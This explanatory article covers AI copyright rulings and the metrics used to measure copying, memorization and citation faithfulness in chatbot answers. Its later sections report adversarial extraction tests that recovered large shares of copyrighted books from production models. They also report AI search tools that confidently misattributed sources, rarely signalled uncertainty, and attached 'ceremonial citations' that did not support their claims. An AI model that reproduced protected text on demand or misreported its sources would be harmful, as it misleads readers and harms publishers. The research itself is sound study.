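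In October Stein reached the opposite result on fiction. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two ChatGPT outputs about Martin's books. One summarized *A Game of Thrones*, and Law360 quotes a line from that summary: "Viserys marries off Daenerys to Khal Drogo, a powerful Dothraki warlord." Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* describes the other as an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*.

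Stein accepted that the summaries left out many plot twists, but he called them "attempts at abridgment or condensation" of the setting, plot and characters. As Loeb & Loeb explain, he contrasted them with the *Mother Jones* summaries, which condensed only material that copyright doesn't cover. He took no view on whether the outputs were fair use.

Sag thinks this goes too far. He argues, as Diab recounts, that an ordinary reader wouldn't find a brief summary substantially similar to a full novel, and that if Stein is right, countless plot summaries on Wikipedia have the same problem. The objection is a good one, because the *Twin Peaks* guide spent almost six pages on each episode, far more detail than a chatbot's summary gives of a long novel. *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, points out that OpenAI will get another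 chance to make the argument at summary judgment.

The November ruling went against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. The plaintiffs, who include Condé Nast, *The Atlantic*, the *Guardian* and the *Los Angeles Times*, attached 75 outputs to their complaint. Fifty were verbatim copies, and the other 25, which the plaintiffs call "substitutive summaries", mixed copying with close paraphrase. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, Cohere argued, much as OpenAI had, that the summaries differed from the articles in tone, style, length and sentence structure. McMahon disagreed because some outputs copied several paragraphs whole. Diab mentions one that copied eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with tiny changes.

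The ruling is less informative about paraphrase than its result suggests. Cohere had asked McMahon to dismiss the claim over summaries, and she answered largely by pointing to copied paragraphs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* suggests that Cohere may have meant only the outputs that don't repeat text, though McMahon didn't read the motion that way. The publishers said all 25 summaries contained some verbatim copying, so she never had to rule on one that was entirely paraphrased.

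The Cohere case advanced only procedurally in 2026. Cohere filed its answer. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in the OpenAI cases, took over disputes about evidence (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*). Summary judgment motions are due by 18 December 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*, 2026), so a decision on whether the summaries infringe is unlikely before 2027.

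### What separates the three rulings

Stein's two rulings differ mostly because one concerned fiction and the other news. Daenerys's marriage is Martin's invention, so a summary that reports it takes something Martin created. A summary of a *Mother Jones* investigation reports real events, which *Mother Jones* doesn't own.

Length explains less. Stein counted the brevity of the *Mother Jones* summaries in their favour, but a plot summary is usually far shorter relative to its novel than a news summary is to its article, and the claim over Martin's novels still survived. Cohere also relied on a percentage, saying that its summary of a *Toronto Star* article copied or paraphrased only 19.9 percent of the original, almost exactly the share that saved Exhibit 21E.

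The publishers replied with older cases in which 3 to 13 percent had been enough. They also pointed to a 201-word output with 140 words copied or paraphrased from a 307-word article. McMahon declined to set a threshold.

The important difference between the two news rulings is how closely the outputs followed the articles. A list of key points breaks up the order the reporter chose, but the publishers say Cohere's summaries kept the articles' organization and emphasis, and often their phrasing.

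Tone is the least reliable guide. Stein counted a different tone in favour of the *Mother Jones* summaries and a shared "tone and feel" against the summary of *A Game of Thrones*. But copyright doesn't protect style as such, and the summary of Martin's book also shared his plot and characters, which copyright does protect.

### Are new sentences enough?

Cohere defended its summaries by saying that they put "the abstracted facts into new and original sentences", a phrase from Walker's explanation of why Exhibit 12E was lawful. The argument is serious, because if a newspaper owned the facts it reported, however they were worded, a rival couldn't report the same scandal the next morning. An AI system that reads an article and states its facts in new words is doing what newspapers have always done with each other's stories.

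But Exhibit 12E had new phrasing, sentence structure and arrangement. The 20 abstracts that infringed also had their own English wording, but they infringed because they kept Nikkei's structure. New sentences are good evidence that a summary takes only facts, but they don't prove it.

The publishers respond that order, emphasis and narrative are expression. Their best worked example is a Cohere summary of an article in *The Oregonian* about political displays in Portland schools. Both texts begin with a new rule, go back to how it came about, and then turn to the teachers' union and its grievance. The publishers call this order neither chronological nor obvious. They also compare the wording of the two texts. The article describes a union guide "drawing pushback" after a "districtwide upheaval", and the summary describes one that "has faced backlash" after a "dust-up in the district".

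The phrases are convincing evidence that the model rewrote the article line by line, but weaker evidence that it took anything protected, because a word like "pushback" shows little creativity. The argument from order has a similar problem, because copyright covers an arrangement only if it is original, and a great many reporters would start with the news, then give the background, then the objections. The publishers' argument is stronger when they consider these similarities together. They cite a case about J.D. Salinger's letters in which the same appeals court protected even ordinary phrases when a copier combined them with a run of close paraphrases.

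In Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, lawyers outside the case also say that news organizations suing over training must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for journalism.

### Output B with the facts removed

Output A needs little analysis because it repeats 240 words verbatim. Newman cited a Supreme Court case that found substantial similarity in an excerpt of 300 to 400 words, some of them unprotected. Output B has no comparable verbatim passage, so a judge would have to go through it line by line.

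Besides B's four opening sentences, a later one also matters. "Pell Creek was in effect drinking out of its own drain" reworks the Courier's line that the town "drank from its own drain".

| Line of B | Facts anyone may report | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Calloway now leaves her kettle outside | She does | The choice to open the story there |
| Her water seems normal but has four times the permitted nitrate, and boiling makes it worse | All of it | Setting the harmless look against the test result, straight after the kettle |
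| The paper sampled 31 wells and 19 failed | Both numbers | Nothing |
| The county had known since 2019 and said nothing, so people drank the water for seven years | All of it | Holding back the county's silence until after the tests |
| Pell Creek was drinking out of its own drain | The water was contaminated | The image |

The detail of the kettle on the porch is mostly fact. Noticing it took a good eye, but copyright doesn't protect that skill, and a rival paper could print the detail tomorrow. The decision to begin the article with it belongs to the reporter.

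The order is better evidence for the Courier. A chronological account would start with the county's first bad result in 2019. The Courier starts with one woman, moves to her water, widens to the whole town and then goes back to 2019, and B follows the same order. A defence lawyer would rightly say that feature writers often open on an affected resident, but the sequence as a whole is still more distinctive than the *Oregonian* one.

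The drain image is the clearest example of copying. The water's contamination is a fact, but the image is separate from that fact, and the reporter invented it just as a novelist invents a plot. B copies the image even though it uses different words.

B took some of the Courier's expression, but only a little. Its order resembles that of the 20 infringing abstracts, but the amount it took is closer to Exhibit 21E. B took an opening, a sequence and one image, while Comline's infringing abstracts used about two-thirds of the protected material. As a newspaper, the Courier also has to show more copying than a novelist would.

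Its claim over B could probably survive a motion to dismiss, particularly before McMahon. At trial either side could win, but without the drain, OpenAI or Cohere would be more likely to.

An AI company could remove most of the doubt by changing very little:

> County officials have had a failing nitrate test from Pell Creek since 2019 and never told residents. Of 31 private wells sampled there this spring, 19 failed. One resident's water has four times the nitrate allowed in public supplies, and boiling it made matters worse.

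This version gives the same main facts in a new order, as Exhibit 12E does, and uses neither image. It is almost certainly lawful, even though it gives readers at least as much reason to skip the Courier's article. The test for copying does not depend on how many readers an answer keeps away.

### Why C probably doesn't infringe

Output C gives the number of failed wells, the county's 2019 test and its failure to warn anyone. Apart from those facts, it contains only the Courier's name and the link. Its wording is original, and it doesn't begin with Calloway or follow the article's order.

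By Walker's point about crucial facts, the Courier doesn't own the three things C picked out, even if it says they mattered most in its investigation. Naming the paper shouldn't cause trouble either. In *Nihon Keizai*, the trial judge found that Comline infringed Nikkei's trademark by naming it as the source, but the appeals court reversed that part of the judgment.

A claim over C would therefore probably end as the *Mother Jones* claim did. The Courier could still sue over the full copy of the article that the system fetched to write those 40 words.

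## Text overlap: measuring how much was copied

Walker and his colleagues compared 22 abstracts with 22 articles by reading them. Nobody can read millions of chatbot answers that way, so experts on both sides of the OpenAI litigation use software to count the words an answer shares with its source. The counts are easy to compute, and anyone with the two texts can check them. But every word counts the same, whether or not copyright protects it.

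### The formulas

One sentence from output B is short enough to score by hand. The Courier wrote, "The Courier tested 31 private wells in Pell Creek this spring, and 19 of them failed." The matching sentence in B is, "The local paper sampled 31 private wells, and 19 failed." Ignoring punctuation, the Courier's sentence has 16 words and B's has 10. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so B's sentence contains eight 3-grams, from "the local paper" to "and 19 failed".

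| Measure | Formula | B's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | Length of the longest unbroken sequence that both texts contain | 3 words |
| Containment (3-grams) | Shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the answer | 1 ÷ 8 = 0.13 |
| Jaccard similarity (3-grams) | Shared n-grams ÷ all distinct n-grams in the two texts together | 1 ÷ 21 = 0.05 |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared 2-grams ÷ 2-grams in the reference text | 3 ÷ 15 = 0.20 |
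| ROUGE-L | Length of the longest common subsequence ÷ words in the reference text | 7 ÷ 16 = 0.44 |
| Coverage | Answer's words that lie in shared fragments ÷ words in the answer | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |
| Density | Sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ words in the answer | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |

Containment depends on which text you divide by. Dividing by the source's n-grams instead of the answer's gives the share of the source that appears in the answer, here 1 ÷ 14. Jaccard similarity is the same both ways, but it falls when the texts differ in length. A 200-word answer copied entirely from an 800-word article scores only about 0.25.

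Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to grade machine summaries against summaries written by people. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts. A common subsequence is a list of words, such as "the 31 private wells and 19 failed", that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. A high score against a human summary is good, but a high score against the article itself suggests copying.

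Grusky, Naaman and Artzi introduced coverage and density in 2018 to distinguish news summaries that copy sentences from those that rephrase them. Software cuts the answer into the longest fragments that also occur in the article. In B's sentence these are "the", "31 private wells", "and 19" and "failed". Squaring the lengths gives long fragments much more weight, so one ten-word fragment adds 100 to the sum, compared with ten for ten scattered words.

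### Scores for the four answers

Suppose A is one unbroken passage with nothing added. Except for B's longest run, the scores below for B and C compare B's first four sentences and all of C with the Courier's opening paragraph. D's scores count only its quotation, so its true coverage is higher.

| | A (verbatim) | B (close paraphrase) | C (three facts and a link) | D (comparison and criticism) |
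|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run, in words | 240 | 6 at most | 2 | 30 |
| That run as a share of the article | 30% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 3.75% |
| Answer's 3-grams found in the article | 100% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.58 | At least 0.12 |
| Density | 240 | 1.3 | 0.8 | At least 3.6 |

A stands out on every row, but the scores are misleading for B and D. D has the best fair use argument of the four, but it scores higher than B on longest run, 3-grams and density because it quotes openly while B rewords. B scores zero on any search that counts only runs of seven or more words.

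Coverage counts single words, so it does detect overlap in B, but it gives nearly the same score to C, which is almost certainly lawful. Most of the words that B and C share with the article are names, numbers, and common words like "the" and "and".

Two sentences in B show how badly a word count can mislead. The one about the 31 wells has a coverage of 0.70, but it takes only unprotected facts from the Courier. The other, "Pell Creek was in effect drinking out of its own drain", reworks an image that the reporter invented, but its coverage is only 0.27 because it shares just three of its 11 words, "its own drain", with the Courier's phrase.

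A judge sets the facts aside before comparing the texts. Software could imitate that by removing names and numbers before counting overlap, which would help a little. Someone would still have to decide that the drain is an invention and the nitrate reading is a fact.

Counting also cannot distinguish criticism from reprinting. D's 30 quoted words would score the same in an answer that reprinted them without comment. The argument about volunteers that follows the quotation might make D's use fair, but it shares almost no words with the article. Ignoring quoted text would clear D, but it would also clear A if the chatbot put quotation marks around all 240 words.

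### A matching rule for training copies

The news publishers have their own overlap rule, which compares their articles with the defendants' copies, not with AI answers. PPC Land reports that the Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles where both at least 80 percent of the 3-grams appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The software first removes quoted material and anything that isn't a letter.

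The rule is meant to show that a particular article was in the training data. A file in a training set may also hold menus, advertisements or other articles, so it makes sense to measure how much of the article appears in the file. The extra text doesn't lower that figure. Requiring a 16-word run in common guards against false matches with long files that happen to contain most of an article's common phrases.

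Ziff Davis requires 95 percent word containment for an exact match. For a revised version of an article, it accepts 80 percent if the Jaccard similarity of the single words is also above 50 percent. Without the Jaccard condition, a big enough file would match almost anything, since it would contain nearly every ordinary word. Articles below the thresholds would go to a jury.

Output A falls below the 80 percent threshold in the publishers' rule. It contains about 30 percent of the Courier's 3-grams, and an answer would need to reprint around 640 of the article's 800 words to reach the threshold. This strictness suits the rule's purpose, which was to find matches that nobody could seriously dispute. But a defendant would be misusing the rule by arguing that an answer was lawful because it fell below 80 percent.

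### Repeats in ChatGPT conversations

The best-known overlap figures in the litigation measure how often ChatGPT repeats its sources to real users. All the figures below, including those OpenAI credits to its opponents' experts, come from two briefs OpenAI filed on 4 September 2026, one in the news cases and one in the authors' case.

| Who searched | What they searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
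| OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations, for news articles | 24 verbatim repeats (0.00012%) |
| Experts for the Times and Daily News | Conversation logs | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis's expert | Conversation logs | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting's expert | Conversation logs | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept's expert | Conversation logs | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI's expert | The same 20 million, for 212 books | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim repeats (0.00007%) |
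| The authors | 108 million conversations, for their books | 31 repeats (0.00003%) |

The repeated passages were short. OpenAI reports that the longest verbatim passages from news articles were 29 and 43 words, but doesn't say whose expert found them. Of the 14 book passages, twelve were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. Output A's 240 words would be more than five times the longest news passage reported from these logs. The Authors Guild (2026) contends in its brief that the models do reproduce the authors' text to end users.

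The percentages aren't directly comparable because they can't all have the same denominator. The Intercept's rate, applied to 20 million conversations, would come to less than half of one conversation, so its expert must have searched a larger set. OpenAI divides by conversations, though the 20 million conversations contain 95 million outputs. Dividing by outputs would make its book rate just over a fifth as large.

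A publisher would want to divide by a different number, the conversations in which somebody asked about the news. The filings don't give that number. If it were 1 percent of the sample, the 24 repeats would amount to one in about 8,300 news conversations, and if it were 0.1 percent, one in about 830. A repeat would be uncommon either way, but the second rate is about a thousand times the one OpenAI quotes.

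An estimate of the total amount of copying has to cover all of ChatGPT's use. The publishers say in The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) that OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations for storage. At OpenAI's rate, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 repeats of these publishers' articles. Judging by the logs, most of these repeats probably wouldn't infringe on their own, because 43 words is about 5 percent of an article the length of the Courier's.

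### The quarrel over the sample

The publishers also want Judge Stein to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all. Their July motion makes several complaints:

- OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations that the parties had agreed to sample. It had deleted more than a million of them, and it swapped out another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.
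- Its first version of the sample carried 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge called it "unusable". A later version still hid many of the publishers' names and web domains, which made searching harder.
- The replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked things up on the web.

According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI replied on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were objecting to practices that are routine in heavily litigated cases.

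The replaced tenth of the conversations probably matters less than the publishers suggest. Even if the missing conversations contained repeats at ten times the usual rate, the count would rise only from 24 to about 46. The shortage of web lookups is more serious, because the model seems most likely to repeat a long passage or paraphrase closely when it has just fetched the article.

The larger set of logs doesn't solve this problem because, by the publishers' account, the 88 million older conversations, which OpenAI collected for its own tests, include no web lookups. The 108 million conversations are therefore good evidence about what ChatGPT repeats from memory but much weaker evidence about grounded answers. OpenAI's expert judged that the user could easily have told where the text came from in 63 of the 68 alleged repeats of news articles.

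### Tests that ask for the text

The results of a log search depend on what users happened to ask. The test that used prompts about 710 random articles avoids this weakness. It found no repeats in over 68,000 outputs.

That is a strong result for ordinary articles, but 68,000 overstates how much the expert sampled, since the outputs concern only 710 texts. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no hits, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. For 710 articles that limit is about 0.4 percent, so there could still be hits on up to about 45,000 of the 10.8 million works in the case.

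A random draw also favours OpenAI because it selects mostly old articles. Over 95 percent of the Times articles in the suit appeared before the end of 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Models mostly memorize text that occurs many times in their training data, and a council report from 1962 seldom does. OpenAI would find it harder to pass a test on the hundred most widely quoted investigations of the past decade.

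Both sides also tried to force the models to repeat articles, using prompts that no ordinary reader would write. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 such prompts about 19 articles, one from each outlet, and recovered 2.3 percent of the text on average. The publishers' much larger effort, by OpenAI's account, recovered text from under 2.6 percent of the articles, and under 4.4 percent of the text of each.

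In an article as long as the Courier's, 4.4 percent is 35 words. OpenAI compares that share with the 16 percent of a book that experts managed to recover in *Google Books*. The 2.6 percent would amount to about 157,000 of the roughly six million articles that the Times alone is suing over. Even with a low average, a few articles could have been reproduced nearly whole.

If Stein wants to know whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper for its readers, the logs are better evidence than the forced tests because they record what readers received, though they have a gap in their coverage of web lookups. The forced tests show what the model retains, so they bear more on whether training left copies of articles inside it.

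### How much of a book a model remembers

Researchers have studied that last question mostly with books. According to OpenAI's brief in the authors' case, models memorize because training rewards them for predicting common patterns and doesn't distinguish a common idiom from a famous paragraph that hundreds of websites quote. OpenAI removes duplicate text before training and teaches its models to refuse requests for copyrighted passages. Its output filter covers only a selection of passages that tests showed to be at risk of being reproduced, since checking output against trillions of words would take too long.

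*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures how much of a book a model has memorized. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so researchers can compute how likely the model is to produce a given passage. Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, counting a passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) as memorized if the model would reproduce it at least half the time. The model had memorized 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta.

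Such a gap makes any average across books nearly meaningless. The heavily memorized books included popular titles by Dan Brown, J.R.R. Tolkien and George R.R. Martin as well as works in the public domain. For some books, the Llama models remembered ten times more than the researchers' worst-case guess. The researchers warn that the scores don't prove a model will recite a whole book, though they did reconstruct one highly memorized book in a separate experiment.

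It was natural to suppose that commercial products, with their refusals and filters, would do better. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four of them on 14 books. Its main score is the share of a book that comes back in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter novel the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
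| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Most of the experiments recovered much less, typically part of the first chapter before the text diverged from the original. The researchers call their results a loose lower bound and do not rank the products, because each result depends on one model, one book and one procedure. All four models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

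The low figure for GPT-4.1 fits what OpenAI reports about its older models. The authors' expert sent those models more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest unbroken passage they returned was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 percent of the novel. Other companies can't rely on OpenAI's numbers, however. The book results also need testing before anyone applies them to newspapers, because thousands of web pages quote Harry Potter and very few quote a story about wells in a small town.

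### Copying without the words

Output B would pass every test described so far. *CopyBench* (2024), which uses copyrighted fiction, is the main attempt to measure its kind of copying. The researchers listed the main events and characters of each book, asked models to write, and counted how many appeared in the output. An output with enough of them counted as a non-literal copy, even if it shared no long run of words with the book. Another language model judged whether events matched, which introduces its own problems.

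Larger models copied more, both literally and non-literally. From the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to the 70-billion-parameter version, literal copying rose from 0.2 to 10.5 percent of outputs, and non-literal copying, meaning copied events and characters, more than doubled from 2.3 percent. Training a model to follow instructions often reduced literal copying, but in some models it left non-literal copying unchanged or increased it. Methods that block copied text as the model writes had the same limitation. A filter like OpenAI's looks for sequences of words, so it probably does little to prevent paraphrase.

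In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi used human judges instead. Thirteen experts checked 50 AI-written research documents for borrowed ideas and judged that 24 percent closely paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Plagiarism software did poorly at finding these cases. Expert review is slow and expensive, but it is closer to what a court does.

Neither method is easy to apply to news, where two texts that describe the same event are usually just reporting the same fact. Someone would have to list details like the kettle and the drain by hand before software could look for them.

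Order is easier to score. Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings, checks whether each pair of facts that two texts share appears in the same order in both. The score is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing ones, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for exact reversal.

Six facts from the Courier's opening make 15 pairs: boiling makes the water worse, the nitrate is four times the limit, the paper tested 31 wells, 19 failed, the county had known since 2019, and it told nobody. B swaps only the boiling and the nitrate, so 14 pairs stay in the Courier's order and B scores (14 − 1) ÷ 15, or 0.87. The safer rewrite of B, which starts with the county's failing test, keeps only two pairs in that order and scores (2 − 13) ÷ 15, or −0.73.

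That matches the legal analysis better than any of the word counts. But the score is useful only where the source's author had a real choice about the order. Two reporters who each describe a trial day by day would score close to 1 even if neither had read the other's account.

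## Faithfulness and attribution: measuring whether an answer reports its sources correctly

Another group of measures checks whether the source supports the answer's claims, regardless of wording or order. Researchers often grade grounded answers this way, and an AI company might want to show a judge a high score. A publisher may see the score differently, because an answer that reports an article perfectly can leave little reason to read the article.

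### Four scores that sound alike

Output D illustrates the definitions well because it mixes eight borrowed claims with two of its own. Suppose it has nine links, one on each borrowed claim and one on its criticism of the sampling, and that one of them, on the state survey's result, wrongly points to the Courier.

| Measure | Formula | Output D |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Claims that the sources support ÷ all claims | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
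| Attribution accuracy | Claims credited to the source they came from ÷ claims that came from a source | 7 ÷ 8 = 0.88 |
| Citation precision | Links that support the claim they are attached to ÷ all links | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 |
| Citation recall | Claims that their own links support ÷ all claims | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |

Attribution accuracy and citation precision can differ even when every link works. If D linked to a copy of the Courier's story on Yahoo, the link would support the claim and count towards precision, but readers who clicked it would visit Yahoo instead of the Courier.

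None of the four scores measures truth. If the Courier's laboratory misread a sample, output B repeats the mistake and keeps a perfect score for faithfulness. A true statement that appears in none of the sources counts as unsupported.

Citation precision and recall became familiar in 2023 through the ALCE benchmark and an audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues. The systems they tested are long out of date, but the definitions are still useful.

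### Checking an answer claim by claim

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, applied the standard procedure to the summaries that Google places above its search results. It has four steps:

1. Software saves the answer and the text of the pages it cites.
2. A language model splits the answer into single claims of one fact each. It replaces pronouns with names so that every claim makes sense alone.
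3. The model compares each claim with the cited pages and chooses one of five labels.
4. The researchers add up the labels. "Clear" and "vague" count as supported, and the other three as unsupported.

Steps 2 and 3 used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning model. The table gives an example of each label and the label's share of the 98,020 claims.

| Label | What the cited pages do | Example of a claim | Share |
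|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | State it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support it in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Disagree with each other | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Contradict it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Don't mention it | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival | 7.0% |

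The labels in these examples are sometimes strict and sometimes lenient. "Orbits" was not counted as supported because Artemis II was due to loop around the Moon without entering orbit, though many readers would accept the word. The finishing time for the Oscars was counted as supported, although the only page that gave it was about the previous year's ceremony.

Two people checked the model's judgments on 100 claims, 20 for each label. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. After they settled their differences, the model matched them on 98 of the 100 claims. That is a good result, but the sample included only 20 of the 82,933 "clear" verdicts, which matter most, and one of those 20 was wrong.

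The model was worse at splitting answers into claims. The same kind of check on 100 answers found only 24 badly formed claims out of 1,379, but the model missed 273 facts, about 17 percent of the total. Even the paper's worked example, about the 2026 draft of American football players, lists 13 claims but leaves out that ESPN will broadcast the event. Missed facts never reach step 3, so the results don't show whether the sources support them.

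### Errors in Google's AI Overviews

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries, about half of them on sports. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583. Queries phrased as questions got one 65 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for the rest.

The cited pages didn't support 11.0 percent of the claims. In nearly two-thirds of those cases, the pages never mentioned the claim. The faithfulness of an answer was largely independent of the quality of its sources.

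The 11 percent is probably too high as an estimate of Google's mistakes. The crawler skipped Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, although YouTube was the site Overviews cited most. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 percent. Also, only 48 percent of claims on climate queries passed, mostly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the crawler read the cited pages. Health queries had the highest pass rate, at 95 percent.

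In another respect, the test was generous because it compared each claim with all the cited pages together. A claim with the wrong link still passed if a different cited page supported it. The study therefore measures faithfulness, not citation recall, which would be lower. A reader who follows the link beside a sentence needs that page to support it.

The failure rate is 11 percent when counted by claim, but 58 percent of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, because a typical one makes about 13.

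### Broadcasters check four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and the study counted results by answer.

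| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The sourcing grade combines faithfulness and attribution. The journalists judged whether the sources supported the claims, but they also counted an answer with no direct link as a significant problem. Since 42 percent of Gemini's answers had no direct link, its 72 percent rate of significant sourcing problems is largely a failure of attribution, and many of the unlinked claims may have been right.

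The wording of the questions probably made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. One answer claimed to draw on NPR and listed 11 sources, none from NPR. But the broadcasters lifted their blocks on AI crawlers for the test, which gave the assistants better access than they normally have.

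Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained of "ceremonial citations", links that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the answer linked to nine VRT articles but used only three. One of the unused articles was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Citation precision is meant to detect links like these, which faithfulness doesn't measure.

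Faithfulness checks also miss some errors that a journalist would notice. When Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, the answer repeated jokes from a satirical column as if they were ordinary reporting. A claim checker would mark those statements as supported because they appear on the cited page.

The judges worked for the organizations whose reporting was at stake. Project teams rechecked every significant problem, but the EBU gives no figure for how often two journalists would grade the same answer alike. The results are also old. BBC journalists had run a similar test some months earlier, and the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two. The broadcasters wanted to repeat the study regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no repeat seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance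 frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 figures in July.

### Tracing a passage to its source

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a test of attribution alone. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into eight AI search tools, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and link (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*).

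The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. They seldom admitted doubt. ChatGPT identified 134 of its 200 articles wrongly and signalled uncertainty only 15 times. The errors took several forms:

- **Wrong source:** DeepSeek credited 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong one.
- **Dead links:** 154 of Grok 3's 200 prompts produced links to error pages.
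- **Copies:** Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, despite a partnership with the paper.

A licence didn't guarantee better results. The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to Hearst, which has a content deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT recognized only one of its ten excerpts and gave no link for that one.

The test is a poor guide to how often a grounded answer links to the wrong page. A grounded system already has the address of the page it answers from, but these tools had to find the address from a passage, which is closer to what a model does when it answers from training and then has to name a source. The researchers also ran each query only once, and some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers. A tool that can't reach an article should still report that, but most of these tools guessed.

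### How a faithful answer replaces its source

These studies treat errors in AI answers as the problem, and they are a problem for readers. But fixing them may create a different problem for publishers, because people open most news articles mainly to learn what they report. This is less true of columns that people read for the author's voice, and it would be false of novels.

A faithful answer gives readers that information correctly. Faithfulness doesn't measure how much of it they get, because it counts only the claims in the answer. B scores 10 of 10 and C scores 3 of 3, but if the Courier's article makes 40 claims, B includes a quarter of them and C less than a tenth. The argument therefore also requires a measure of completeness, the share of what the reader wanted that the answer supplies.

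The last premise is that the more completely an answer supplies what someone wanted, the less they need to open the source. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports the best direct evidence, a British survey that Ipsos ran for AOP, a publishers' group. Some people stopped at the AI answer because it was sufficient, and others stayed to ask the chatbot more questions. Only 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click on a media link. People are poor at predicting their own clicks, and publishers have an interest in the result, but the premise is close to common sense.

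If all this is right, an AI company that makes its answers more faithful and more complete also makes them better replacements for the articles. Whether an answer is complete depends on the question, so even C can keep a reader from visiting the Courier.

One objection is that a faithful answer with a correct link can send readers to a publisher they would never have found. Xu and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that 30 percent of the sites cited by Overviews appeared nowhere else on the first page of results, so the link may be those publishers' only chance of a visit from that search. But a faithful answer can contain no links at all, so the objection depends on attribution accuracy, which is scored separately, and on people clicking.

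A more serious objection is that an unfaithful answer can keep readers away from its sources just as well as a faithful one. Someone who sees only the Overview can't tell that the page it cites contradicts it. An answer that looks right stops that person from clicking, whether or not it is right. Faithfulness may therefore matter very little to whether a single answer displaces its sources. It probably matters more over months, as people learn which tools they can rely on and stop checking the sources.

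### Faithfulness as a test of transformation

The four answers about Pell Creek get these scores:

| Output | Checked against the article alone | Checked against every source it used |
|---|---|---|
| A (verbatim) | 100% | 100% |
| B (close paraphrase) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| C (three facts and a link) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| D (comparison and criticism) | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
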